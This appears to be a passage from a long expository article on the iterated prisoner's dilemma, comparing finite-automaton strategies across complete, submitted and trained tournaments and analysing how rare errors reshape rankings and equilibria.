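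Kretz sees a tendency for somewhat cooperative strategies to do better as memory grows, but doubts that memory itself is the cause. A larger class contains more cooperative strategies, so each has more partners. The effect of self-matches supports this explanation, since they matter a good deal in the class of eight, where a strategy's own copy is a large share of its opponents, and hardly at all in the classes of 8,192.

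### How long a match has to be

In a longer match, a machine's early losses count for less. If one strategy falls a point behind another at the start but scores a thousandth of a point more per round in the long run, it needs a thousand rounds to catch up. Large classes of machines contain many pairs this close.

Kretz ran the largest class for up to 30,000 rounds, and some results that had seemed final started changing again. Rounding errors may have contributed, so Kretz treats the results for that class as preliminary and recommends that experimenters check whether 20 rounds more or fewer would change their result. Most published tournaments have far fewer entrants, and Kretz thinks their matches were probably long enough.

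### How many different machines there are

A complete tournament of machines with a given number of states needs a list without duplicates. Drawing two states, giving each a move and choosing where its two transitions lead produces 8 × 8 = 64 machines with a fixed starting state. Many of them play identically:

- In 32 machines both states have the same move, so the machine plays always cooperate or always defect.
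- In 8 of the other 32, both transitions from the starting state lead back to it, so the machine never reaches its second state and again plays always cooperate or always defect.
- The remaining 24 all behave differently.

With the two constant strategies, this makes 26. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) get the same number in the same way in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. These are also the 26 behaviours found among the 32 one-round tables, because when a machine's two states have different moves, its move shows which state it is in.

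The number of distinct strategies grows quickly with the number of states. In computer science, a finite automaton usually reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. If the string is the list of the opponent's moves and "accept" means cooperate, counting automata with distinct behaviours is the same as counting strategies. The blog post *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) gives 26 behaviours for at most two states, 1,054 for at most three, 57,068 for at most four and about 3.8 million for at most five.

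### Every machine with two or three states

In June 2026 the scientist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, in *Games between Programs*, ran complete tournaments of finite automata. The article counts 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three, and gives no reason for the difference from 26 and 1,054. Wolfram's payoffs are negative, like years in prison:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
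| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Grim trigger won the two-state tournament with a long-run average of about −0.87, and tit for tat was far down the ranking. Wolfram had long distrusted tit for tat's reputation because that reputation rested on a collection of programs that people happened to submit.

The payoffs are on the same boundary as 5, 3 and 1, since R = −1 is exactly halfway between T = 0 and P = −2. Grim trigger ranks above always defect because Wolfram counts each behaviour only once.

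A hand calculation for all 26 behaviours, including self-matches, gives the same order. Grim trigger averages −0.88, always defect −1 and tit for tat −1.40, while the average of the whole field is −1.5. Much of tit for tat's shortfall comes from its matches against machines that alternate between cooperating and defecting. A participant in *Games between State Machines*, an online discussion of Wolfram's article, suggested this explanation, and the payoffs support it. Always defect averages −1 against a machine that alternates regardless of what its opponent does. Tit for tat answers each defection one round late, so it alternates too and averages −1.5.

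Grim trigger takes the lead in Wolfram's tournament only after 13 rounds. The 26 behaviours show where the delay comes from:

1. In round 1, grim trigger cooperates while half the field defects. It averages −2, and always defect averages −1.
2. In round 2, it still cooperates with every machine that opened by cooperating, and 8 of those 13 now defect. It averages −1.5 against always defect's −1, so it is 1.5 points behind in total.
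3. From round 3 on, it averages −23/26 per round. This is 3/26 of a point better than always defect, so it needs 13 more rounds to draw level.

When all 26 machines compete, the two strategies are therefore tied after 15 rounds, and grim trigger leads from round 16. With three-state machines, the top of the ranking settles only after more than 500 rounds. Until then the leading machines overtake one another irregularly, because the averages combine many cycles of different lengths.

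### What extra states buy

Wolfram also let machines of one size play machines of another. These are the highest average scores:

| States of the machine | States of its opponents | Best average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.97 |

The ten-state figure comes from a search, so a better machine may exist. Wolfram started with one machine and tried 1,000 random changes, each to a state's move or to a transition, keeping those that did not lower the average.

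Each added state improves a machine's score against two-state opponents, but by less each time. Even a player who knew in advance which of the 26 behaviours it faced could average at most −0.69, because it could never get more than −2 against always defect, or more than −1 against machines such as grim trigger and tit for tat. No single machine can reach that average, for the same reason that the repeated game has no dominant strategy.

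Machines that gain from extra states do so at the expense of smaller ones. When three-state machines play one another, the best score is slightly below the best among two-state machines. Grim trigger is still the best two-state machine against three-state opponents, but it averages −0.97, and its lead over always defect shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03.

Wolfram's explanation is that a large machine can use different parts against different opponents. The clearest example comes from another game, matching pennies, in which one player scores 1 if the two moves match and loses 1 if they differ. In this game, the search found a ten-state machine that beats every two-state machine in the long run. Its path depends on the opponent's moves, so it settles into different subsets of its states against different opponents. It still averaged 0.603 against the 956 three-state machines, but it lost or drew when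 none of its parts suited the opponent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, specialisation helps less, because a good reply to a retaliating opponent scores no more than cooperation. The best four-state machine gets nearly the same results against the 22 two-state opponents as the best three-state machine. They behave differently only against grim trigger and a machine with the same constant average of −1 as always defect.

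### States and memory depth

Benítez and Kretz measured a strategy's size by how far back it looks, while Wolfram counted its states. A table that looks back n rounds needs at most 2^(2n−1) states as a Moore machine, because each state only has to record the player's last n moves and the opponent's n − 1 moves before the latest one. The machine reads the opponent's latest move as its next input. The 16-reply tables need up to 8 states and the 64-reply tables up to 32.

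The conversion often fails in the other direction. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) defines memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds that always determines the next move. Tit for tat has depth 1. A strategy that cooperates if the opponent has cooperated in at least half of all rounds has infinite depth, because a move from any point in the past can affect its next move.

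Even a small machine can have infinite depth. Gaffney and colleagues describe one with two states, using the convention that attaches moves to transitions. In state 1 it cooperates whatever the opponent does, and in state 2 it copies the opponent. Each cooperation by the opponent switches the state. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the machine's reply to a defection depends on whether the opponent has cooperated an odd or even number of times, so no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to predict it.

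This strategy needs three states as a Moore machine. A two-state Moore machine has a depth of at most 1, because its last move reveals its state. The size of the smallest machine with unlimited depth therefore depends on the convention used to define machines.

To find a machine's depth, Gaffney and colleagues look for pairs of different states that the same recent moves could have led to, then trace each pair back through earlier rounds. If the trail ends, its length gives the depth, and if it loops, the depth is infinite. They found that 13 of the 17 finite automata in the Axelrod library have infinite depth, including all four with two states. The four with finite depth have three or four states and look back only two or three rounds.

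Gaffney and colleagues prefer depth as a measure of complexity because it doesn't depend on how someone wrote the strategy down. A raw count of states does, since a machine can contain duplicate states or states it never enters. For example, the 16-state machine that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained never uses two of its states. Removing duplicate and unused states gives a minimal count that depends only on the convention, and Kalai and Stanford linked this count to the strategy itself.

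Depth measures how much of the record an observer needs to predict a player's next move, while the minimal number of states measures how much the player has to store. The number of states is the relevant measure for a player with limited memory, and a strategy of infinite depth can be among the strategies that need the fewest states.

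## Tournaments of submitted and trained strategies

In the complete tournament of 16 tables, tit for tat averaged 2.504 points a round and came sixth. In Axelrod's first tournament it averaged 2.52 and came first. People had written Axelrod's programs to do well, and most of the programs punished defection, so exploitation earned far fewer points than it does in a complete field.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

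For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists from five disciplines, who sent in 14 programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. The eight entries that never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds, took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504 points a match, while the best of the others averaged 401. The eight earned about 600 points in matches against one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

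The order of the eight programs depended mostly on the two kingmakers. The more important one, by Leslie Downing, estimated how often its opponent cooperated after it cooperated and after it defected, then chose the plan that would score highest if the estimates were right. It initially assumed that its moves did not affect its opponent's, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat and one other program reacted in a way that soon led it to cooperate. The other six did badly against it. Grim trigger came last of the eight because it never cooperated again after an opponent defected.

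Tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and all the entrants had his analysis of the first. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats, and it came 24th.

A program called Tester defects in the first round to see whether its opponent retaliates. If the opponent does, Tester cooperates and plays tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects in every second round. Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates and averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 points a round, while Tester averages 4. Tit for tat retaliates in round 2, wins back the 5 points it lost, and then earns 3 a round for the rest of the match. Tester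 came only 46th, but it lowered the scores of more forgiving programs.

Tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed this to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives after one retaliation, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing. He also recalculated the results six times, each time giving much more weight to a different type of opponent. Tit for tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other.

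### Running the old programs again

The code for the first tournament is lost, but Axelrod-Python, the project that maintains the Axelrod library, rebuilt the entries from Axelrod's published descriptions. Its *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* shows that tit for tat usually doesn't win the rebuilt version. In three runs that differed only in the random numbers used, tit for tat came fourth, first and third, and Bernard Grofman's program won the third run. The top six programs score so close together that five repetitions may not have been enough to separate them. The rebuilt programs may also differ from the originals, because some of the descriptions are vague.

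The second tournament can be reproduced more reliably because its entries survive as Fortran code. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, changed the code only as much as modern compilers required and called the original functions from Python. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His paper lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds) but gives the average as 151, so the fifth must have been 156.

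Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat had the highest average score, 2.878 a round, and won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, averaged 2.861 and won 31%, so it could easily have won in 1980 with different random numbers. It behaves much like tit for tat, with added rules for escaping from mutual defection and from alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems to be random or very uncooperative, and if so starts defecting.

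Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, usually by no more than three places. Among the leaders, Danny Champion's program moved the most, falling from second in 1980 to 12th. Its code never reset a counter of the opponent's cooperations, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected this but don't know whether the error affected the original result.

The programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average. Knight and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

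To find out how much the result depended on the exact list of entrants, Knight and colleagues took 209 other strategies from the Axelrod library and added every possible set of one to four of them to the original field. This made almost 79 million tournaments, whose results they could calculate from stored match scores.

| Strategies added | Tournaments | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
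| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

These percentages aren't comparable with the 63% above because the scores here are averages over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the effect of luck, and only the newcomers vary. It is unclear why tit for tat's share falls and then rises again.

Larger changes did remove tit for tat from first place. When Knight and colleagues combined the original programs with the library into a field of 272, Borufsen's program was the best of the 1980 entries, in 16th place. When they kept the original field but reversed each move with a probability of 1%, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues consider the second test a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more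 forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors.

Tit for tat's win is therefore a sound result about the strategies in Axelrod's tournament. In a blog post on the work, Knight (2025) writes, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

Entrants can also deliberately shape the field of strategies. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, 60 of them from a team at Southampton University. The team's programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places.

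### Nachbar's objection

Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit for tat led for a thousand generations. Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation did well there only because the set of strategies was restricted.

Axelrod's matches had a finite length. When every strategy is available in a finite game, cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first, and constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. If no entrant counts the rounds, this unravelling doesn't start, and many different mixtures of cooperative, retaliating programs can be stable. Nachbar points out that Axelrod's restricted game has a continuum of equilibria with pure cooperation and none with pure defection.

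In Nachbar's simulations of the finite game, cooperation was eventually exploited and went extinct, but the population could first settle for long periods into a partly cooperative state that looked stable.

Two points count in Axelrod's defence. First, entrants to the second tournament did not know how long matches would last. Each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, and Axelrod shows that with the usual payoffs a population of tit-for-tat players is stable as long as the next round is at least two-thirds as important as the current one. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium for the entrants even with every strategy allowed. Second, a machine needs about 200 states to count to round 200, so players with small memories could not time a defection for the end of a match even if they knew when it was coming.

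Neither point makes the simulation good evidence about which strategy wins in the long run. Constant defection is also an equilibrium when the length of the game is unknown, and Axelrod's field left it out. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018), every equilibrium of the repeated game can be upset by some sequence of new strategies. A population with an unlimited supply of new strategies therefore keeps moving between equilibria with different amounts of cooperation. Axelrod's simulation could not show this because no new programs entered it.

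### Strategies trained against a library

Axelrod's entrants had to guess what they would face. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let an optimiser work against the actual opponents. "Dominant" in their title means that the strategies win tournaments. They used several kinds of strategy:

- lookup tables, which choose a reply from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves;
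- tables of the same kind that hold probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed replies;
- finite automata with 4 or 16 states;
- hidden Markov models, which are automata whose moves and transitions are partly random;
- small neural networks with 17 inputs, such as the opponent's last move and its total number of defections.

The lookup table has 64 entries, as many as Benítez's three-round tables, but it keeps a permanent record of how the opponent opened instead of the third most recent round.

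The automata attach moves to transitions. A 16-state machine has 32 transitions, each with 16 × 2 = 32 options for the next state and the reply, so there are 32^32, or about 10^48, ways to fill them in. The trained machine uses only 14 of its states, so it would need at most 28 states as a Moore machine.

No search can cover more than a tiny part of that space. By default, the training started with 40 candidates and played each of them against the opponents many times. It kept the best 10, made 30 new candidates by combining and randomly changing existing ones, and repeated this for 500 generations, producing roughly 15,000 new machines. It selected candidates by their average payoff, regardless of how many matches they won.

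Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies in 200-round matches and repeated it 50,000 times. They ran it both without errors and with a 5% chance that each move would be reversed. DBS, in the table below, is a human-designed program that models its opponent and was made to cope with errors.

| Strategy | Score without errors | Matches won, out of 175 | Score with 5% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
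| Lookup table | 2.955 | 48 | outside the top 15 |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 | 41 | 2.392 |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 | 57 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine trained with errors | 2.919 | 40 | 2.515 |
| Neural network, 5 hidden nodes | 2.912 | 43 | 2.410 |
| 4-state machine | 2.910 | 37 | 2.393 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 32 | 2.573 |

In tournaments without errors, trained strategies took the first eleven places. The 16-state machine came third overall and never finished below tenth in 50,000 tournaments, while tit for tat won none of them. The differences at the top are small, with the 4-state machine only 0.042 points a round behind the 16-state one, and the form of the strategy seems to matter little. When Harper and colleagues restricted a deterministic table to the previous round alone, training produced grim trigger, which also does best among the small machines when each distinct behaviour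 is counted once.

The 16-state machine won about a third of its matches. Always defect won about 162 of 175 but ranked far below the top on points.

The leading strategies never defect first, so when one meets a player who always cooperates, both earn 3 a round. They also cooperate steadily with one another and with other strong strategies. Against weaker opponents, which tend to defect early, they retaliate quickly, and they exploit those that don't respond well to retaliation. Unlike always defect, they only take advantage of opponents that have already defected. In a sample table from Glynatsi and colleagues, which lists the top five strategies of one tournament, the trained lookup table defected after about 16% of the rounds in which both players had cooperated. If it never defects first, its opponents in those matches must have defected earlier and then returned to cooperation.

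Errors change the ranking a good deal. DBS came first, followed by the neural network and the 16-state machine, both trained with errors. The 16-state machine trained without errors fell to tenth. Training with errors lowered the 16-state machine's score by 0.033 points a round in games without errors and raised it by 0.14 in games with them. However, DBS takes about six times as long to run as the error-trained machine, and it doesn't win when the error rate is 1%.

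### Thousands of random fields

Harper and colleagues mostly tested their strategies against the opponents used in training. Glynatsi and colleagues varied the opponents across 11,400 trials. In each trial, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the library and chose a match length of up to 200 rounds. They then ran four tournaments with the same entrants, one standard, one with errors, one with matches that ended at random, and one with both. For the last three types, they focused on tournaments where the chance of an error or a random ending was at most 10% per round, which left about 1,150 with errors, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both.

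Each strategy's distance from first place was divided by the largest possible distance so that fields of different sizes could be compared. A score of 0 is a win and 1 is last place. The ordinary 16-state machine had the second-best median score in standard tournaments, 0.01, which is equivalent to finishing one place behind the winner in a field of 101. It ranked first in tournaments with random endings, 14th in those with errors, and outside the top 15 in those with both.

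Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, no strategy does well in every setting. Judging by their figures, one exception seems quite strong. The 16-state machine trained with errors came fourth, second, second and fourth in the four kinds of tournament, and its worst median was 0.048. Strategies trained without errors, or against a narrow group of opponents, sometimes beat it in the conditions they were trained for. This is overfitting, in which a system adapts to details of its training data that don't recur elsewhere.

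They also looked for traits shared by successful strategies. Five came out of the analysis:

- It pays not to defect first, provided that matches are long or free of errors.
- A strategy should retaliate readily when matches are short and be more generous when there are errors.
- It helps to be a little envious, in the sense of sometimes earning more than the opponent. Extortionate strategies, which try to do this to everyone, rarely do well.
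- Complicated rules are not a handicap.
- The cooperation rate should suit the field. In most kinds of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

The third and fourth contradict Axelrod, who advised players not to be envious or too clever. The fifth may explain why tit for tat did so well in 1980. Because it copies its opponents, its cooperation rate stays close to theirs.

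These are correlations, so I would not treat them as instructions. A program that cooperated at random in 75% of rounds would have matched the average cooperation rate in Axelrod's second field, but it would have given its opponents no reason to cooperate. In the regressions, the traits and the features of the tournament together account for only 37% to 54% of the variation in rank.

### What happens in a field nobody has seen

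The random fields test whether a strategy depends on particular opponents, but every opponent comes from the library that the trained strategies learned from. Knight and colleagues' field of 272 strategies is a slightly broader test because it adds Axelrod's original entries. The trained lookup table stayed first, and 11 of the top 16 were trained strategies. The 16-state machine fell from fourth to sixth. Omega tit for tat, a human-designed variant that tries to break cycles of retaliation, rose from twelfth to third. Training carried over fairly well to this larger field, although the library already contained versions of some of the old entries.

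In the opposite experiment, Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies, including the trained ones, to Axelrod's field. When they added one strategy at a time, none of the 209 won. Tit for tat won 177 of those tournaments, Borufsen's program won 31, and another original entry won one. With four newcomers, an original entry still won more than 98% of the time. The strategies that easily beat tit for tat in a large, varied field would have lost to it in 1980.

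A tournament win is good evidence of how a strategy will do against a similar field of opponents. Keeping some opponents out of training and testing on them afterwards can help show how well it does against others. Even this test fails if the new opponents have studied the winner. Entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had studied the first and read that tit for two tats would have won it, and that strategy came 24th in the second.

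## What mistakes do to the ranking

Most of the tournaments so far assumed that players make every move as intended and see each other's moves correctly. In practice, players sometimes misplay or misread a move. A player that misplays defects when it meant to cooperate, or the reverse, and both players see the actual move. A player that misreads records the opposite of what its opponent did. A single error of either kind can ruin a match between two copies of a very successful strategy.

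### One slip in three matches

Suppose two copies of the same machine are cooperating and one of them defects by mistake. The table shows the moves that follow, with the erring player's move first.

| Round | Two tit for tats | Two grim triggers | Two win-stay lose-shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the slip) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | D, D | C, C |
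| Average from then on | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |

After one mistaken defection, two tit for tat players take turns defecting, and two grim trigger players never cooperate again. With two win-stay lose-shift players, the one who made the mistake earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. The player who made the mistake loses nothing, since 5 + 1 equals two rounds of mutual cooperation, but its partner earns 1 point over those two rounds instead of 6.

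A misread move has the same effect one round later, when the player who misread it defects. A misplayed move can take a round longer to have its full effect, because a Moore machine changes state only in response to its opponent's moves and so doesn't respond to its own mistake. When two grim triggers or two win-stay lose-shifts play each other, the player who made the mistake cooperates once more before both defect.

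The next error can end the alternation between two tit for tats, but it may lead to mutual defection instead of cooperation. Romero (2011) calculates in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that two tit for tats spend a quarter of an infinite match cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. With the usual payoffs, each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. The result holds for any error rate above zero, because rarer errors lengthen every phase in the same proportion.

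If each player misreads 1% of moves, two win-stay lose-shift machines average 2.95 points per round. Grim trigger, which won the complete tournament of two-state machines, becomes one of the worst partners for its own copy. Two grim triggers cooperate for about 50 rounds and then defect for good, so they average about 1.5 over 200 rounds and 1 in the long run.

Tit for tat can still win a tournament despite its weakness if its rivals are worse at recovering from mistakes. Axelrod found that it came first even when players misread 1% of moves, and he thought it did well because it readily forgave. But it finished below tenth place in the recent rerun of his second tournament, where players misplayed 1% of moves. The different kinds of error may explain the disagreement.

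### The complete tournament with rare errors

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studies the 16 one-round tables when players occasionally misplay a move. It calls a strategy a self-cooperator if two copies cooperate almost all the time as errors become rare, and a self-defector if they almost always defect. Win-stay lose-shift (1001) is a self-cooperator and grim trigger (1000) is a self-defector, although they differ in only one entry.

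Their paper is about evolving populations, but one can also use their rules to replay the complete tournament by hand. The error-free column below uses the 200-round matches of the original tournament. The other figures are averages for infinitely long matches as the error rate approaches zero. The last two columns include self-matches.

| Machine | Against always defect | Against grim trigger | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against tit for tat | All 16 tables, no errors | All 16 tables, rare errors |
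| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.99 | 2.93 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

The order of the four machines in the full field doesn't change. Errors mostly reduce what retaliating machines earn from one another, and many of the 16 tables are still easy to exploit. Tit for tat, which exploits nobody in the long run, loses the most.

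Errors change the ranking when only grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and always defect compete. Without errors, grim trigger and tit for tat tie for first with a long-run average payoff of 2.5 per round. With rare errors, win-stay lose-shift leads with 1.69, followed by tit for tat with 1.63, and grim trigger and always defect tie at 1.5. These averages include matches between copies of the same machine. Without those matches, win-stay lose-shift comes last when errors occur.

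Errors also remove the duplicate strategies that distorted the original tournament. Table 0100, for example, is no longer a copy of always defect. A slip can start it cooperating with a constant defector, and it keeps cooperating until another slip stops it. Every entry in a table matters once players can misplay moves, so no two of the 16 tables behave the same.

### Cooperation between two-state machines

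The rule that lets win-stay lose-shift recover quickly from a mistake also makes it do badly against always defect. It earns only 0.5 a round while the defector earns 3. If two copies of win-stay lose-shift each earn less than 3 a round from each other, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to always defect.

Romero works out exactly when this happens. Players in his model choose machines with at most two states, misread each move with probability ε and care only about the long-run average. He sets the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. Defecting on a cooperator earns 1 + L, and being exploited costs L. He looks for robust equilibria, which survive small changes in the payoffs, and for positive L he finds only two kinds:

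- both players end up always defecting, whatever the value of L;
- both play win-stay lose-shift, provided that L is smaller than (1 − 2ε)³.

Always defect earns (1 + L)/2 against win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates half the time. Two win-stay lose-shifts earn 1 − 3ε + 6ε² − 4ε³ each, where ε is the error rate. Always defect therefore earns more against win-stay lose-shift than win-stay lose-shift earns against itself when L is above a limit, and less when L is below it. The limit is 0.94 with 1% errors, 0.73 with 5% and 0.51 with 10%.

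The proof covers few machines because errors remove many of the differences between them. When machines sometimes misread moves, the starting state stops mattering in the long run, and grim trigger eventually becomes always defect. The 26 behaviours that are distinct without errors reduce to 11 with different long-run payoffs.

For other payoffs, Romero shows that two win-stay lose-shifts are in equilibrium at small error rates if R is larger than both S and (T + P)/2. The second condition also decided whether grim trigger or always defect did better in the complete classes. Baek and colleagues find the same boundary in a version of the game where cooperating costs one player c and gives the other a benefit b. In a population of win-stay lose-shifts, always defect does better than win-stay lose-shift once c is more than half of b.

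Axelrod's payoffs lie exactly on this boundary. Without errors, always defect and win-stay lose-shift both earn 3 per round against win-stay lose-shift. With 1% misreadings, always defect still earns 3, but win-stay lose-shift earns 2.95. So with these payoffs, two win-stay lose-shift players are not in equilibrium at any positive error rate. Lowering T from 5 to 4 would restore the equilibrium for small error rates.

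Romero also proves a result for machines of any size, as long as every state can be reached from every other. If two such machines are in equilibrium whenever errors are rare enough, they must spend nearly all their time in cycles that give each player the most it could get against the other's machine. Otherwise one player could switch to a machine that plays a fixed test sequence after an error, works out the other machine's state from its replies and steers it into a better cycle. Two tit for tat machines don't meet this condition, because each player could get nearly 3 a round against the other's machine by always cooperating.

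### When players move in turn

Win-stay lose-shift can repair an error because both players move at the same time and defect together once. If they take turns, this doesn't happen. Zagorsky and colleagues played all 26 two-state behaviours against one another in an alternating version of the game, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. With 5% errors and 100 rounds, two players who never erred would earn 200 points each. These are the scores of some machines against their own copies:

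| Machine | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 190.0 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 106.5 |
| Tit for tat | 104.5 |
| Grim trigger | 28.1 |
| Always defect | 10.0 |

Forgiver, table 1011 in the complete tournament, answers a defection with a single defection. In the alternating game, two copies return to cooperation within three rounds after a mistake. When both players move at once, they get stuck in the same alternation as tit for tat, because each player's single punishment triggers the other's. Which machine is good at repairing errors therefore depends on the timing of the moves. Always defect exploits Forgiver about as much as it exploits win-stay lose-shift in the simultaneous game. Forgiver loses 36.1 points, while the defector earns 148.4.

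### Why two states are not enough

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, look for strategies that meet three demands:

- *Efficiency*: two copies cooperate almost all the time as errors become rare.
- *Defensibility*: no opponent, however complicated, can earn more than the strategy over any repeating cycle.
- *Distinguishability*: the strategy earns more than an unconditional cooperator when the two play each other. Without this, unconditional cooperators can spread through a population by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

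No table that remembers one round or less passes, because none can meet the first two demands together. One-state machines fail at once, so a two-state machine needs a cooperating state c and a defecting state d.

1. To keep cooperating with its copy, it must stay in c when the opponent cooperates.
2. To resist always defect, it must go from c to d after a defection and stay in d after another. If it went back to c, as win-stay lose-shift does, the defector would exploit it every second round.
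3. The only open choice is what it does in d when the opponent cooperates. If it returns to c, it is tit for tat. If it stays in d, it is grim trigger.

Both are defensible, but after errors two tit for tats average 2.25 and two grim triggers average 1.

The underlying difficulty, which Murase and Baek (2020) describe in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, is that a player should forgive a mistaken defection and punish a deliberate one, but can't see the opponent's intention. Yi and colleagues get around this by having players take responsibility only for their own mistakes. A player can recognise its own mistake by comparing what it did with what its rule required. A tit-for-tat player's required move depends on the opponent's move in the round before, so it has to remember two rounds to make this comparison.

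### A four-state solution

Of the 65,536 two-round tables, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only 8 are both. Four of those also meet the third demand. Yi and colleagues pick the one that also recovers when both players slip at once, and call it TFT-ATFT. It normally plays tit for tat, but after its own mistake it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the opponent's last move. It switches back once both players cooperate again or the opponent has defected twice in a row while TFT-ATFT cooperated.

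*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2019) converts the 16-entry table into a four-state machine by merging histories that lead to the same future play.

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | C | Trust | Punish | Keeps cooperation going |
| Punish | D | Trust | Punish | Stops a defector from gaining repeatedly |
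| After a slip | D | After a slip | Apology | Tests whether the opponent retaliates |
| Apology | C | Trust | Trust | Accepts one punishment without answering it |

The machine enters the third state only when it defects by mistake during mutual cooperation. Suppose one of two copies does this in round 1. Its partner moves to the punishing state, and both defect in round 2. In round 3 the player who slipped cooperates while its partner still defects, and in round 4 both cooperate. Each earns 6 points over the first three rounds instead of 9. If the opponent cooperates unconditionally, the machine stays in the third state and keeps defecting until another error, which satisfies the third demand.

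The machine enters its apology state only after its own error, so the opponent can't force it there. The machine can therefore be lenient in that state without becoming exploitable. Its four states cover only the most common error, and a version that tracks every possible error needs six.

Any strategy that meets the first two requirements is a best reply to itself as errors become rare. Two copies of it average R each. An opponent that plays something else earns no more than the strategy does, and the average of their two payoffs can't exceed R. The opponent therefore earns at most R and gains nothing by playing differently. This argument doesn't require R > (T + P)/2, so it holds for T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, where win-stay lose-shift fails.

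The guarantee depends on rare errors and very long matches. Two copies that fall into mutual defection stay there until one cooperates by mistake, which takes on the order of 1/ε rounds. With 1% errors that is about 100 rounds, so the theory is of little use for a 200-round match. The strategy also tolerates misread moves, but only if they are much rarer than misplayed ones.

### Faster repair with a longer memory

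Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find every table with a memory of three rounds that is both efficient and defensible. They call these tables friendly rivals. There are about 7 trillion, or roughly one table in 2.6 million.

One of these strategies, CAPRI, stands out because five rules describe it. It cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for its own mistake, punishes an opponent's mistake once, takes any chance to recover from mutual defection, and defects in all other cases. After a slip, the partner defects once while the player who slipped cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each player loses 1 point from the slip, compared with 3 under TFT-ATFT.

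A repair this short requires remembering three rounds. Suppose a player defected and then cooperated, while its opponent cooperated and then defected. The player may have defected by mistake and then been punished, in which case it should cooperate now. But it may instead have punished the opponent, only for the opponent to defect again when the player returned to cooperating. A player who remembers only two rounds can't tell these cases apart, and an opponent who defects at the right moments can gain 5 points on it every four rounds.

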